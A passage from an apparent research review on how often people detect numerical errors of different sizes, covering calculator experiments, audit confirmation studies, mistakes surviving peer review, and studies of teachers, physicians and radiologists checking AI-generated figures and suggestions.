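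LaCour and colleagues distinguish deliberate checking from what they call a passive threshold, the point at which an answer attracts attention by itself. In Study 1, they tried to encourage deliberate checking by delaying the answer by four seconds on some calculators, which gave students time to estimate it. The delay did not significantly affect students' suspicion.

In Study 3, the researchers offered a random draw for twelve $5 gift cards among the top 15% of performers, but this did not help much either. These students scored higher on a numeracy test than those in the earlier studies, averaging 16.6 against 14.4 out of 28, so they probably tried harder. Yet they were not significantly more suspicious than the students in Study 2. Suspicion doubled on the tuition problem but fell slightly on the age problem.

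In *Detecting Data Errors in Organizational Settings*, Klein reports that incentives helped people detect errors in data in other experiments. Perhaps incentives work better when people know there are errors to find. The students in Study 3 had a reason to get the answers right but no particular reason to doubt the calculator.

Numeracy had a more consistent effect. In the three studies, each additional correct answer on the numeracy test raised the odds that a student would be suspicious on the age and tuition problems by 13% to 27%. More numerate students used the calculator about as often as less numerate students, so avoiding it does not explain their advantage.

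The two rule-breaking answers are further evidence that a large error can be easy to miss. A product of two positive numbers below one must be below one, so 0.5 × 0.9 cannot be 3.45, but this rule helps only if the checker thinks of applying it. The answer was more than seven times too high, the largest relative error in the experiments, yet only 26% of the students who used the calculator for this problem in Study 2 showed suspicion. The researchers had expected rule-breaking answers to attract more suspicion than answers that were only too large, but did not find this.

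Catching one error did not make the students much more careful either. Those who became suspicious of the age or tuition answer did not use the calculator significantly less on later problems. Their earlier suspicion predicted whether they would notice the rule-breaking answers in Study 3, but not in Study 2.

Another problem shows how recomputation can fail to catch an error. Students in Studies 2 and 3 had to simplify −5.25², this time with a calculator that worked properly. By convention the square applies only to 5.25, so the answer is negative. Only 7 of the 120 students in Study 2 got it right. Most typed 5.25 × 5.25, and nearly all of those students gave a positive answer because they thought the two minus signs would cancel. A checker with the same misconception would get the same wrong answer when recalculating and take it as confirmation.

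### Wrong answers that look right

A wrong answer can also be hard to notice because it looks like the right one. Most experiments on the split effect do not separate this resemblance from closeness in value. Domahs, Domahs and colleagues (2007) separated the two in *Neighborhood consistency in mental arithmetic* by using wrong answers that were equally far from the right one. For 8 × 4 = 32, both 28 and 36 are wrong by four, but only 36 shares its first digit with 32.

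The 24 participants took 23 milliseconds longer to reject wrong answers that shared the correct answer's first digit, and accepted them more often. They took 100 milliseconds longer to reject wrong answers that belonged to a neighbouring problem. For 8 × 4, for example, 28 and 36 are the answers to 7 × 4 and 9 × 4, whereas 29 and 37 are not in the multiplication table.

Tronsky (2016), in *The Obligatory Activation of Practiced Complex Multiplication Facts*, found a similar pattern with harder products. Participants practised problems such as 4 × 14 and then judged answers to them. Their error rate was five percentage points higher for wrong answers that shared the first digit with the right one. However, these answers were also slightly closer to the right one (4.8 away on average, compared with 6.3), so the split effect may explain part of the difference. Wrong answers that were correct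 for another practised problem raised the error rate by six points.

Pan and colleagues found the opposite effect of shared digits. Their participants saw the problem on a screen but heard the proposed answer. When a wrong answer belonged to a neighbouring problem, they rejected it faster if it shared its first digit with the correct answer (340 milliseconds instead of 361). Accuracy did not differ significantly.

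Several differences between the experiments could explain this conflict. Pan and colleagues point out that the earlier experiment displayed the problems for only a tenth of a second. Their participants had to wait for a signal before responding, so they may have done much of their thinking before the measurement began. Hearing "thirty-six" may not draw attention to a shared digit the way reading 36 does. Avancini, Galfano and Szűcs (2014) report in *Dissociation between arithmetic relatedness and distance effects is modulated by task properties* that the effects of numerical distance and of neighbouring problems also depend on the task.

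It is therefore too early to conclude that shared digits generally hide errors. In any case, a delay of 23 milliseconds would make no practical difference to someone reviewing a report, though a higher error rate might.

The effect of neighbouring problems may be more relevant to AI output. A model that copies last year's revenue, or a figure from the next row of a table, gives the right answer to a slightly different question. Such a figure may seem familiar to a reviewer who knows the data, which could make it harder to reject. This is speculation based on multiplication tables, where people have memorised the neighbouring answers.

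These experiments used wrong answers with the same number of digits as the right one, so they don't test misplaced decimal points, where the difference in appearance is smallest relative to the difference in value. Thimbleby and Cairns point out that many devices space digits equally whether or not there is a decimal point between them, so 35 and 3.5 look almost the same. The casing can also hide the point from someone viewing the display from a poor angle. In such cases, a reader may misread the wrong number as the right one.

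### Checking entered data and published figures

People who check numbers at work usually have whole tables or documents in front of them, but few experiments with such materials vary the size of the errors. One exception is *Powers-of-Ten Information Biases* (Ricketts, 1990), which studied what happens when recurring figures are all wrong by the same power of ten, either too high or too low. Few people detected the problem. Detection did not rise significantly with the size of the error, or when people had specific instructions to look for it.

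This situation differs from the one in the split effect, despite the apparent contradiction. When every figure in a series is ten times too high, the figures are consistent with one another, so a manager who compares this month's sales with last month's sees nothing unusual. Ricketts also notes that such figures are hard to verify against an outside source.

In the formula, the checker's estimate shifts by the same amount as the stated figure, so the gap between them is zero whether the figures are wrong by a factor of ten or a thousand. An AI system that reads thousands as millions throughout a document would make this kind of error, and a reviewer who uses one part of the document to judge another could easily miss it. The people in Ricketts's study who detected the errors had better strategies for searching and verifying, which suggests that the way people check matters more than whether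 they are told to check.

Data entry should be easier to check, because the original is available. Barchard and Pace (2011), in *Preventing human error*, randomly assigned 195 undergraduates to three methods of entering data from 30 sheets. One group entered the data once, another also checked the entries by eye, and a third entered everything twice so that mismatches would reveal mistakes. They warn that a single wrong entry can reduce a moderate correlation to zero.

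*Unreliable numbers*, a paper on the design of number-entry systems, cites data-entry experiments in which visual checking resulted in 30 times more errors than double entry. Checking by eye against the original is in principle a form of recomputation, but a person looking back and forth between two columns of numbers may not compare them as exactly as this requires.

This comparison doesn't show which errors people missed. Someone who compares digits without thinking about what they mean might respond more to how different two numbers look than to how much they differ in value. That person would find a changed first digit no easier to see than a changed last digit, even though changing the first digit makes a far larger error. To test this, researchers would need to plant errors that vary separately in value and appearance.

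Readers who are not checking may barely take in the numbers. In *Numbers in News Articles*, Appelman ran an experiment with 300 readers of online news articles, some of which contained mathematical errors. Several readers had difficulty recalling or recognising the numbers and errors they had seen. Those who thought they had noticed an error rated the content and its source lower, whether or not the article contained one.

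The experiment did not compare errors of different sizes. But if raters of AI output behave like these readers, they also approve less of a correct answer when they wrongly believe it contains an error.

### What student experiments say about professionals

Most of these participants were students who spent an hour or less on short problems. Because researchers can change the distance between two numbers while keeping the task the same, such experiments give good evidence that numerical distance affects how people judge simple sums. The detection rates are much less likely to apply to professionals.

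Laboratory tasks often contain far more errors than ordinary work. Half of the problems in the experiment by Domahs and colleagues had a wrong answer, so participants had good reason to be alert. A reviewer who has read a hundred correct figures may expect the next one to be correct. Klein (2001), in *Detecting errors in data*, argues that people's expectations about how common errors are can affect whether they detect them, depending on how those expectations develop. The calculator studies are more realistic in this respect because the students had no warning that any answers would be wrong.

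Participants in the split experiments also had everything they needed to work out the exact answer, which raters of AI output often lack. The 82.6% accuracy on close sums therefore probably overstates how often raters without sources would catch errors of a few percent.

People may also trust calculators and AI systems differently. Calculators almost never give a wrong answer to a correctly typed problem, so it was reasonable for the students to rely on theirs. People who have seen AI systems make mistakes have more reason to be suspicious, but an AI system, unlike a calculator, can also give a convincing explanation for a wrong figure.

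Professionals often know their material much better than these students did. *Some Evidence on the Detection of Data Errors* reports that municipal bond analysts detect errors in data, although some earlier research suggested that users of information systems do not. Klein also interviewed 20 such users in various organisations to see whether laboratory findings apply at work, and found strong informal incentives there.

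A university accountant who knows the usual price of a credit hour to within 2% would probably question the $648 that most students accepted.

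## Evidence from financial audits and published mistakes

Since at least the 1960s, researchers have studied how well auditors find errors. Some planted errors in account balances and measured how many people noticed. Others examined records of the errors that auditors had found. These records can mislead because they omit errors that nobody found, and counts of mistakes in published papers have a similar weakness.

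### Why auditors accept small errors

An auditor judges whether a company's accounts are fair as a whole, and can approve them even if some figures are slightly wrong. The limit depends on materiality, which auditors convert into an amount of money using rules of thumb. *Research on the Nature, Characteristics, and Causes of Accounting Errors* (Caster, Massey and Wright, 2000) describes one such rule, under which misstatements are material if they total 5% of net income, or 0.5% of total revenue or total assets.

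For a company with revenue of $100 million and net income of $4 million, materiality benchmarks of 5% of net income and 0.5% of revenue are $200,000 and $500,000. Both compare an error's dollar amount with a company-wide total, so they can rank errors very differently from relative error. If the company records $5,000 of petty cash as $50,000, the figure is ten times too high, but the $45,000 error is immaterial by either benchmark. If it records revenue 1% too high, the $1 million error is material by both.

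To keep audits affordable, auditors usually test a sample of transactions instead of all of them, and they accept some risk of approving accounts with a material misstatement. Caster and colleagues cite a finding that auditors tend to set this risk at 5%.

Small errors are dangerous because they add up. CPA Ireland's *Materiality and its practicalities* quotes a warning in ISA 320, an international auditing standard, against planning an audit to detect only misstatements that are individually material. Auditors therefore plan their tests around a lower threshold, called performance materiality.

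The combined effect of small errors depends on their direction. A hundred errors of $10,000 that are equally likely to raise or lower profit will mostly cancel, typically leaving a net error of around $100,000. If all of them raise profit, the total is $1 million. Managers who want to report higher profits can deliberately create such errors and keep each one below the materiality threshold. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the materiality guidance SAB No. 99 addresses this problem by instructing companies and auditors not to rely exclusively on numerical thresholds, and even immaterial misstatements may break securities law.

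Small errors can also matter when their total is immaterial. Caster and colleagues describe a 1997 simulation by Turner, who planted errors in three balance sheet accounts and three related income statement accounts. The errors were immaterial individually and in total, but they substantially changed some financial ratios, especially measures of profitability, probably because profit is a small difference between two large numbers. If the company with revenue of $100 million understates its costs of $96 million by $400,000, the error is 0.4% of costs and falls below the revenue benchmark, but it raises reported profit by 10%. An AI system that calculates growth rates or margins from slightly wrong inputs can magnify errors in the same way.

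### Asking customers to confirm wrong balances

Auditors check how much customers owe a company by writing to a sample of them. A positive request states the balance and asks the customer to reply whether or not it is right. A negative request states the balance and asks for a reply only if it is wrong. A blank request leaves the balance out and asks the customer to fill it in.

Yeary (1975), in *An Empirical Study of Nonsampling Errors in the Confirmation of Accounts Receivable*, reviews four earlier experiments in which researchers sent out wrong information to see who would object. Davis, Neter and Palmer altered a code number on bank statements. Sauls, Warren, and the team of Hubbard and Bullington altered balances. Yeary then ran a similar experiment with customers of a clothing store.

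| Experiment | Recipients | Error | Reported, positive request | Reported, negative request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis, Neter and Palmer (1967) | Bank customers | Altered code number | 59% | 44% |
| Sauls (1969) | Bank borrowers | About 10% too high | 43% | – |
| Hubbard and Bullington (1972) | Fuel customers | 3–4% too high | 51% | 44% |
| Hubbard and Bullington (1972) | Fuel customers | 2–6% too low | 46% | 35% |
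| Warren (1973) | Credit union members | 5% or 10% | 29% | 17% |
| Yeary | Store customers | 5% or 20% | 46% | 19% |

Recipients missed or ignored around half of the errors even in the more successful experiments. Reporting rates did not rise with error size across the experiments. The fuel customers reported errors of a few percent more often than the credit union members reported errors of 5% or 10%. The businesses had different customers, so this comparison reveals little about the effect of error size, but it suggests that who checks can matter more than how large the error is.

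The code numbers are a useful baseline because a code has no size and can't look implausible. The customers who caught the change must have compared the two statements digit by digit, as the bank had asked. Customers with larger accounts did this more often. The experiment varied only the size of the account, though Yeary later cites this result as evidence that people detect larger errors more often.

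### Yeary's test of error size

Yeary's experiment is the most informative about size because customers of the same store received errors of different sizes. The store, in Stillwater, Oklahoma, had 839 customers with a balance, which averaged $73. In April 1974 Yeary sent requests to 420 of them under the name of a local accounting firm, so that they would look like part of a real audit. A reply counted as correct only if the customer rejected the wrong balance and supplied the right one. The results for positive requests were:

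| Stated balance | Requests | Corrected it | Confirmed it | No reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% too high | 34 | 13 (38%) | 13 (38%) | 8 (24%) |
| 20% too high | 34 | 20 (59%) | 5 (15%) | 9 (26%) |
| 5% too low | 33 | 13 (39%) | 14 (42%) | 6 (18%) |
| 20% too low | 35 | 17 (49%) | 10 (29%) | 8 (23%) |

Customers corrected the larger error more often, whether the stated balance was too high or too low. Yeary judged the difference statistically significant only for balances that were too high, but the samples were small, and the test for high balances was one-sided while the test for low balances was two-sided. If we combine the two groups, customers corrected 39% of the 5% errors and 54% of the 20% errors. A gap at least this wide would arise by chance about one time in twelve. Among customers who replied, the rates were 49% and 71%, a gap that would arise by chance about one time in fifty.

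This is reasonable evidence that detection rates rise with error size outside the laboratory, but the increase is gradual. The detection rate was only 15 percentage points higher for an error four times as large.

It is also a little puzzling that the size of the error mattered at all. Customers could hardly supply the right balance without looking it up or remembering it, and anyone who compares two numbers exactly will see a 5% difference as easily as a 20% one. Perhaps some customers checked their records only when the balance seemed odd. Or perhaps they noticed the smaller error, which averaged about $4 compared with about $16 for the larger one, and didn't think it worth a complaint. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right. The difference hardly matters for training on human approval, because an error that a rater notices but lets pass is rewarded just like one that the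 rater never saw.

Many customers probably knew roughly what they owed. Yeary describes a 1968 study in which Maynes asked credit union members to report their savings balances, some from their records and some without looking at them. Of those told not to look, 49% came within 1% of their true balance and 70% within 5%. If store customers know their debts about as well, most could have recognised a 20% error from memory. But people may remember their savings better than a clothing bill, and only 58.5% of members responded to Maynes, who may have been better informed than the rest.

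### Silence, reminders and blank forms

When customers had to reply only if the balance was wrong, the size of the error had almost no effect. They reported 12 of the 68 balances that were off by 5% and 14 of the 68 that were off by 20%. We would expect this if about four in five recipients never checked the balance or didn't bother to reply. The calculator experiments showed a similar ceiling on detection, and many students there seem not to have compared the answer with anything.

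Yeary concluded that negative requests may give auditors false assurance. American rules on them have since become stricter. According to a regulatory notice on Justia (2023), negative requests may provide enough evidence only when combined with other substantive procedures. An AI developer who counts an answer as good because the user didn't complain makes the assumption these rules guard against.

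Requiring an answer doesn't solve the problem, because people can answer without checking. Yeary sent a reminder to customers who had not answered a positive request. Of the 70 customers who replied to the first letter about a wrong balance, 50 corrected it. Of the 35 who replied only after the reminder, 13 corrected it and 22 confirmed it. Customers who needed a reminder may have been less careful to begin with, so the pressure to reply didn't necessarily cause the wrong confirmations. The Journal of Accountancy calls signing without verification "say yes" behavior. Raters of AI output usually have to judge every item they receive, so they may also approve some without checking.

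A blank request leaves the balance for the customer to fill in, so they can't simply sign to agree with a stated figure. Of 70 customers who received one, 38 gave the correct balance, 8 gave a wrong one, 23 didn't reply and one returned the form without an amount. When a positive request stated the correct balance, 57 of 70 customers confirmed it and none disputed it. Some of those 57 may have signed without looking, as others did when the stated balance was wrong, so this comparison may make the blank request look worse than it is.

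The size of the error also doesn't matter with a blank form, because the customer can't see the company's figure and a correct reply exposes a 5% error as surely as a 20% one. If customers had answered the same way when the books were wrong, blank forms would have exposed at least 54% of errors of any size. Positive requests exposed 54% of the 20% errors but only 39% of the 5% errors.

Blank forms also have drawbacks. When the books are right, the eight wrong replies become false alarms, and auditors must find another way to check the accounts of customers who don't answer. The current American standard, the PCAOB's *AS 2310*, states that blank forms may provide more reliable evidence but might also bring fewer replies because they take more effort to complete.

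### Errors that favour the checker

A checker's interests can affect detection as much as the size of the error. Caster and colleagues review five experiments in which researchers planted equal numbers of overstated and understated balances. In all five, customers reported more of the overstatements, which would have cost them money. In one of these experiments, by Caster in 1990, customers reported only 47% of the errors overall.

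Warren's results suggest that self-interest is the reason. Members of the credit union reported errors that would hurt them (loan balances that were too high and savings balances that were too low) more often than errors in their favor.

Yeary found no such effect. With positive requests, customers corrected 33 of 68 overstated balances and 30 of 68 understated ones. With negative requests, they reported 13 of each. But with samples of this size, the true difference for positive requests could easily be 15 percentage points or more, so the result doesn't contradict the other experiments. These customers may also have cared less because the sums were small.

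If customers report overstatements more readily than understatements, auditors will find more overstatements even when both kinds are equally common. Suppose the books contain 100 of each, and customers report 55 overstatements and 40 understatements. Auditors who look only at the reported errors will conclude that 58% of errors are overstatements, although most of the unreported errors are understatements. Several studies of audit records have found that errors in customer accounts tend to be overstatements. Caster and colleagues warn that this may simply reflect who reports errors to auditors.

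The experiments apply only loosely to AI output. Store customers had their own records and some money at stake, while a rater often has neither, which should make raters less likely to find errors. But raters are paid to check, whereas customers were doing the auditor a favour. The experiments are also old. *Field Data on Accounting Error Rates and Audit Sampling* (Durney, Elder and Glover, 2014) examined 160 audit samples from a large firm and found that accounting errors had become smaller and less frequent than in earlier research. Old records are therefore a poor guide to how many errors accounts contain today, though this finding doesn't show whether customers now check more carefully.

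### What auditors' records can show about size

Audit records seem to offer a direct test of whether plausibility checks catch large errors more readily than small ones. Hylas and Ashton (1982), in *Audit Detection of Financial Statement Errors*, studied 281 audit adjustments and recorded how auditors had found each error. Tests of detail, such as comparing an entry with an invoice, are close to recomputation, while analytical review is a plausibility check.

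| How auditors found the error | Share of small errors found | Share of large errors found |
|---|---|---|
| Tests of detail | 49.9% | 35.3% |
| Analytical review | about 31% | about 31% |
| Expectations from prior years | 3.7% | 15.9% |
| Other procedures | about 15% | about 18% |

If plausibility checks mainly catch large errors, analytical review should account for a larger share of the large errors than of the small ones, but its share was about the same for both. These percentages can't show whether auditors are more likely to detect larger errors, because they are shares of the errors that auditors found, and nobody knows how many they missed.

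Suppose the accounts contained 1,000 small errors and 200 large ones, and auditors found 100 of each, including 31 of each through analytical review. Analytical review would then have found 3% of the small errors and 16% of the large ones, so its detection rate would rise steeply with error size. But the records are also consistent with there being 200 errors of each size, in which case its detection rate would be the same for both.

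For every 100 small errors that auditors found through tests of detail, they found about 62 through analytical review. For large errors the figure was about 88. Analytical review therefore did better on large errors *relative to tests of detail*, as the theory predicts. The unknown number of errors doesn't affect this comparison, because it cancels out of both ratios. The support is weak, though, because auditors choose where to apply each procedure and may stop looking once one reveals an error, so when analytical review raises a question early in the audit, nobody learns whether a test of detail would have found the same error.

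Expectations from prior years show the strongest relationship with error size. Auditors probably remember large errors better than small ones and look again where they found them before. If so, some of the difference comes from where auditors look and not from how noticeable the errors were. Caster and colleagues describe a related problem they call a self-fulfilling prophecy, in which auditors who expect few errors in an account may test it less and therefore find few.

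Other records confirm that such checks find errors. Caster and colleagues cite an analysis by Bell and Knechel of 259 errors found in audits of 28 insurance companies. Analytical procedures and questions to the client uncovered more than 56% of them, while recomputation and tracing entries to documents uncovered 28%. Kinney and Martin combined nine studies of more than 1,500 audits and found that the average corrections reduced earnings and assets by two to eight times the minimum material amount. Auditors therefore remove many consequential errors, but these totals don't show how many large or small errors they miss.

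Experiments with planted errors avoid this problem. In one, Owhoso and colleagues gave auditors a case that contained errors. According to the review by Caster and colleagues, senior staff who specialised in the client's industry caught more mechanical errors, and specialist managers caught more conceptual ones. Both groups did poorly outside their own industry. Specialists should have a smaller s in the formula for a plausibility check, because they can estimate more precisely what an account should contain.

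### Mistakes that survive peer review

Mistakes can also remain in published research after experts have checked it. *To Err Is Human* reports the results of running an AI checker on 2,500 peer-reviewed papers from two AI conferences and a journal. The checker flagged an average of 4.66 mistakes per paper and at least one in 99.2% of papers. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025.

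The researchers confirmed 263 of the flagged mistakes and judged 86 of those to be substantive, meaning that the mistake could change a result, alter its interpretation or confuse a typical reader. The other 177, about two-thirds, were minor. This sample probably overstates the share of mistakes that are substantive, because it came only from papers in which the checker had flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake.

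Published papers may contain two minor mistakes for every substantive one because peer reviewers remove serious mistakes and leave trivial ones, or because authors make mistakes in that ratio and reviewers catch neither kind. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers would need to know what mistakes the manuscripts contained before review, for example by comparing submitted and published versions. The rise in mistakes at NeurIPS is similarly ambiguous, since authors may be making more mistakes or reviewers may be catching fewer.

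The mistakes the AI checker misses in published papers may differ from those it finds. In Litvak's experiment with planted errors, for example, all seven errors that every AI system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of changing it. A count of flagged mistakes would not include them.

The study also has only limited relevance to numerical errors. More than half of the flagged mistakes were in mathematics or formulas, and only 9.3% were in tables or figures. "Substantive" also refers to a mistake's consequences rather than its relative size. For example, one paper gave 500 steps for a procedure in its text and 1,000 in its table, and the human reviewer considered this twofold discrepancy minor.

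### Large errors that nobody noticed

Peer review also lets through much larger errors. One paper in the same study gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs of items when it contained about 0.3 million, an overstatement by a factor of 100. The paper also described training on the first 15 million pairs, which was consistent with the false total. To catch the error, a reviewer would have had to know the dataset or look it up.

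A widely publicized 2024 study in the journal *Chemosphere* reported flame retardants, probably from recycled electronics, in household items including black plastic kitchen utensils. It estimated that people who used contaminated utensils could take in 34,700 nanograms a day of the flame retardant BDE-209. The American reference dose, a daily amount unlikely to cause harm, is 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight, or 420,000 nanograms for a 60 kg adult. The study originally gave this total as 42,000, which made the estimated intake appear to be 83% of the reference dose instead of 8%. *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'* (Liu, Brandsma and Schreder, 2024) later corrected the error.

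Anyone could have found this error by multiplying 7,000 by 60, as the McGill Office for Science and Society does in *Are Black Plastic Spatulas and Serving Spoons Safe to Use?* But few people know how many nanograms of a flame retardant are safe, so neither 42,000 nor 420,000 looks wrong, and the two differ on the page by only a zero. The wrong figure also fit what the paper led readers to expect, that contaminated plastic was a cause for concern. If the paper had said that a 60 kg adult eats 20,000 calories a day, which is also off by a factor of about ten, reviewers would probably have stopped to check.

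The first correction left another large error in place. In *Corrigendum to 'From e-waste to living space'*, Liu, Brandsma and Schreder (2025) explained that they had misinterpreted a formula from an earlier experiment. They reduced the estimated intake from 34,700 nanograms to 7,900. The first correction and the McGill article had both repeated the old figure. Redoing the multiplication couldn't reveal this mistake, because it was in the intake estimate that people compared with the product. To find it, someone had to go back to the experiment the formula came from.

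With both corrections, the estimated intake is about 2% of the reference dose, so the original comparison was wrong by a factor of about 44. Liu and colleagues maintain that their core findings are unchanged because the study set out to test whether household products contained flame retardants. That is fair for the chemistry, but the comparison with the reference dose was probably the most important number in the paper for someone deciding whether to throw away a spatula.

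Yeary's own thesis contains an error of the same type. The main text gives the test statistic for the difference between positive and negative requests as 5.73, which is overwhelming evidence of a difference. An appendix gives it as .0573, with the decimal point two places further left, and states the opposite conclusion. Few people would read the appendix closely, and a committee of specialists in the subject approved the thesis.

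Medicine has more dangerous examples, such as the tenfold errors in infusion rates in the neonatal unit. Ten times the right dose for a newborn may be a normal dose for an adult, so it may not look strange. Children's doses also vary with body size, so even people who work with children every day find it hard to know precisely what dose to expect.

Evidence from a hospital in Mexico suggests that checks during treatment can miss nearly all wrong doses. In *Medication errors in a cohort of pediatric patients with acute lymphoblastic leukemia*, researchers reviewed 1,762 chemotherapy orders after the fact and found errors in 16.9% of them. Most were wrong doses, and staff had intercepted only 3.7% of those. Because the researchers looked for errors that staff had missed, their count of wrong doses is fairly complete, unlike counts from audit records. But they did not sort the wrong doses by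 size, so the 3.7% figure can't show whether staff intercepted tenfold errors more often than small ones.

Very large numbers are hard to judge even without specialist units. Landy, Silbert and Goldin (2013), in *Estimating Large Numbers*, asked American adults to mark numbers on a line that ran from one thousand to one billion. About half placed them roughly in proportion. Nearly all the others put one million close to the middle, although it belongs about a thousandth of the way along. They seemed to treat thousand, million and billion as equally spaced steps.

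Someone with this picture of large numbers may know that a billion is more than a million but not how much more. The words also differ by just one letter, so a thousandfold error in a report can look like a typing mistake or go unnoticed. Converting the figure to a familiar scale makes the difference much easier to see. In a country of 330 million people, a $5 billion annual programme costs about $15 per person, while a $5 million one costs less than two cents.

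## Experiments with people and models reviewing AI output

No published experiment seems to vary the relative error of a figure in AI output and measure how many people notice. The *EduPanel* study came close, because experts caught more planted errors in an AI system's ratings when the false rating was further from the original. But ratings of teaching are opinions on a short scale, so an expert might reasonably let a difference of two points stand. The rest of the evidence is less direct. Some researchers have changed numbers in human-written text, and others have tested how people respond to wrong AI suggestions without varying the size of the error. Researchers have also tested models as reviewers, which matters because developers increasingly use models in place of human raters.

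### One wrong number in a passage

Sakamoto, Sugawara and Aizawa (2025), in *Development of Numerical Error Detection Tasks to Analyze the Numerical Capabilities*, took 5,000 passages from news headlines, scientific papers, Wikipedia, financial tweets and other sources, and changed one number in a copy of each. They then asked seven language models whether a particular number in each passage was wrong. Graduate students and researchers answered the same question for 600 of the 10,000 passages, without searching the internet. The paper's results imply these rates for people and the four best models:

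| Reviewer | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 7% |
| GPT-4 | 74% | 26% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 71% | 32% |
| Mistral (7B) | 59% | 16% |
| GPT-3.5 | 56% | 20% |

GPT-4 caught more errors than people, but it also flagged almost four times as many correct numbers as they did. Under a normal model like the one for plausibility checks, GPT-4 would have caught only about 42% of the errors at the human reviewers' false alarm rate.

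People usually noticed when the researchers had multiplied a number by 100 or 1,000, or added or subtracted 100 or 1,000. They did badly at spotting changes when the researchers had doubled or halved a number, multiplied it by 1.5, or added or subtracted 1 or 10. The paper's discussion puts tenfold errors in neither group, which suggests that people caught them at a rate in between. This broadly matches the detection curve the theory predicts.

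One large exception was that people also caught most changes of 0.1 or 0.5, which are smaller than the changes of 1 or 10 that they missed. Adding 0.1 to an attendance of 24 is conspicuous because it gives 24.1 people, which is impossible, while adding 10 gives a plausible 34.

This also makes the benchmark a poor test of realistic 10% errors. Multiplying 24 people by 1.1 gives 26.4 people, which is obviously wrong, whereas someone who miscounted by about 10% would write a whole number such as 26.

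The human results for each kind of change are also rough, because there were 27 kinds and only about 300 wrong numbers in the passages that people judged, or about 11 per kind on average. The reviewers knew which number to judge, whereas a person reading an AI report must first decide which figures to doubt.

Knowledge of the subject clearly affected how many errors people considered detectable. When the researchers and students classified a sample of the errors, they marked 49% of those in financial tweets as impossible to detect, but only 26% of those in scientific papers. They had rated their knowledge of financial tweets as poor and of scientific papers as excellent.

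An experiment on AI output would need to vary an error's numerical size separately from its appearance. *Tools Fail* (2024), a study in which language models received wrong answers from a calculator, shows that this is feasible. Across its planted errors, the numerical difference and the number of changed characters correlated at only 0.49. Changing 123 to −123 adds one character but gives a relative error of −200%, while changing it to 119 alters two characters but shifts the value by only 3%.

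### Teachers who correct a wrong grade

People may also review output differently when they know it came from AI. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) showed education experts identical student work with a deliberately wrong score that was either too harsh or too lenient. A label attributed the score to either a person or an AI system. The experts could revise the score, and the researchers measured the gap between the revised score and the objective one.

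The participants were 1,339 teachers in Greece, according to the online publication Silicon Canals. In the harsh version, four of the exercise's five parts had a tick, so the work was worth eight points, but the suggested score was five, which is 37.5% too low. A teacher could find the error by adding up the ticks.

When the score was too harsh, the average gap left after teachers' corrections was 22% larger if the label said AI rather than human, but the label made no significant difference when the score was too lenient. The 22% compares the sizes of the average gaps, for example 1.22 points against one point, and is not a detection rate. More teachers may have accepted the harsh score, or they may have raised it by less.

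Judging by their summary, the researchers varied the label and the direction of the error but not its size, so the experiment can't show whether the AI label reduces detection of small errors more than large ones. In the formula for a plausibility check, a checker whose estimate moves towards the stated figure loses much more of their ability to catch a doubling than a tenfold error. If the AI label makes estimates move further, it should have the same effect, but nobody seems to have tested this.

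The direction of the error also mattered in the audit experiments, though customers there had money at stake and the teachers did not. Goulas and colleagues report that teachers who saw a harsh AI score credited the algorithm with more ability and responsibility, and that these beliefs explain over half of the effect. This explanation is less certain than the effect, because the researchers could assign labels at random but not beliefs. General distrust of AI didn't help much. Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, describes the contrast between what teachers said and did.

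If raters behave the same way, they will approve AI figures with errors in one direction more often than figures with equally large errors in the other. Experiments by Egashira and colleagues suggest that this uneven checking can do more harm in training than generally lenient checking.

### Physicians who edit AI drafts

Doctors in some hospitals now receive AI drafts of replies to patients' messages, which they are supposed to check before sending. In 2025, Biro and colleagues tested whether 20 primary care physicians from the Baltimore and Washington area would catch errors in such drafts. Each physician saw 18 messages with AI drafts, and four of the drafts contained errors (PC Med Project, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses to Patient Portal*).

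Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal adequately with the errors, a detection rate of 25% to 35%, according to epocrates, a medical reference service. Physicians sent 35% to 45% of the wrong drafts without any edit, or seven to nine of the 20 copies of each. If these ranges apply to each of the four drafts, at least four physicians per draft changed something else and left the error in place. A developer who treats an edit as evidence of careful checking would therefore be wrong fairly often.

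Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one reply containing an error. This is roughly what we should expect from the detection rate. If a physician has a 30% chance of catching each error, the chance of catching all four is less than 1%.

Some of the errors had serious implications for patients' safety, but these accounts don't give detection rates by severity. The range of 13 to 15 leaves little variation to explain, and four errors are too few to show a trend. Other experiments with AI drafts in medicine don't seem to fill this gap. We can conclude only that physicians missed most errors of a kind the researchers considered important, even though 75% of the physicians judged the drafts to be safe.

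A study of mammograms shows more clearly how a wrong suggestion can override a judgment people are able to make. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested category on a standard scale of suspicion, and the radiologists believed these suggestions came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

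| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups of radiologists did about equally well when the suggestion was correct, so those results alone tell us almost nothing about who was checking. More experienced radiologists did better when the suggestion was wrong, but even the most experienced group still erred more than half the time. The suggestions were simulated, and none were labeled as coming from a person for comparison, so some of this deference may not be specific to AI. The review also raises the concern that fluent, confident text from language models could make people defer more, but none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

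### Estimates that are too rough to help

Sometimes people's own estimates are poor to begin with. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024), participants estimated quantities, received advice from a language model, and could then revise their answers. Half the advice was good and half was poor. Their first estimates were off by 45.7% on average, and their revised ones by 47.0%. If they had followed the advice only when it was worth following, the average error would have been 29.0%.

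Participants tended to either adopt the advice or ignore it, and they often chose wrongly. A person whose own estimate is off by almost half has little basis for deciding whether an AI figure is off by a quarter. Participants' first estimates were also 20.2% too low overall. To people who underestimate this much, a figure that is 20% too low will look about right, and the correct figure may look high.

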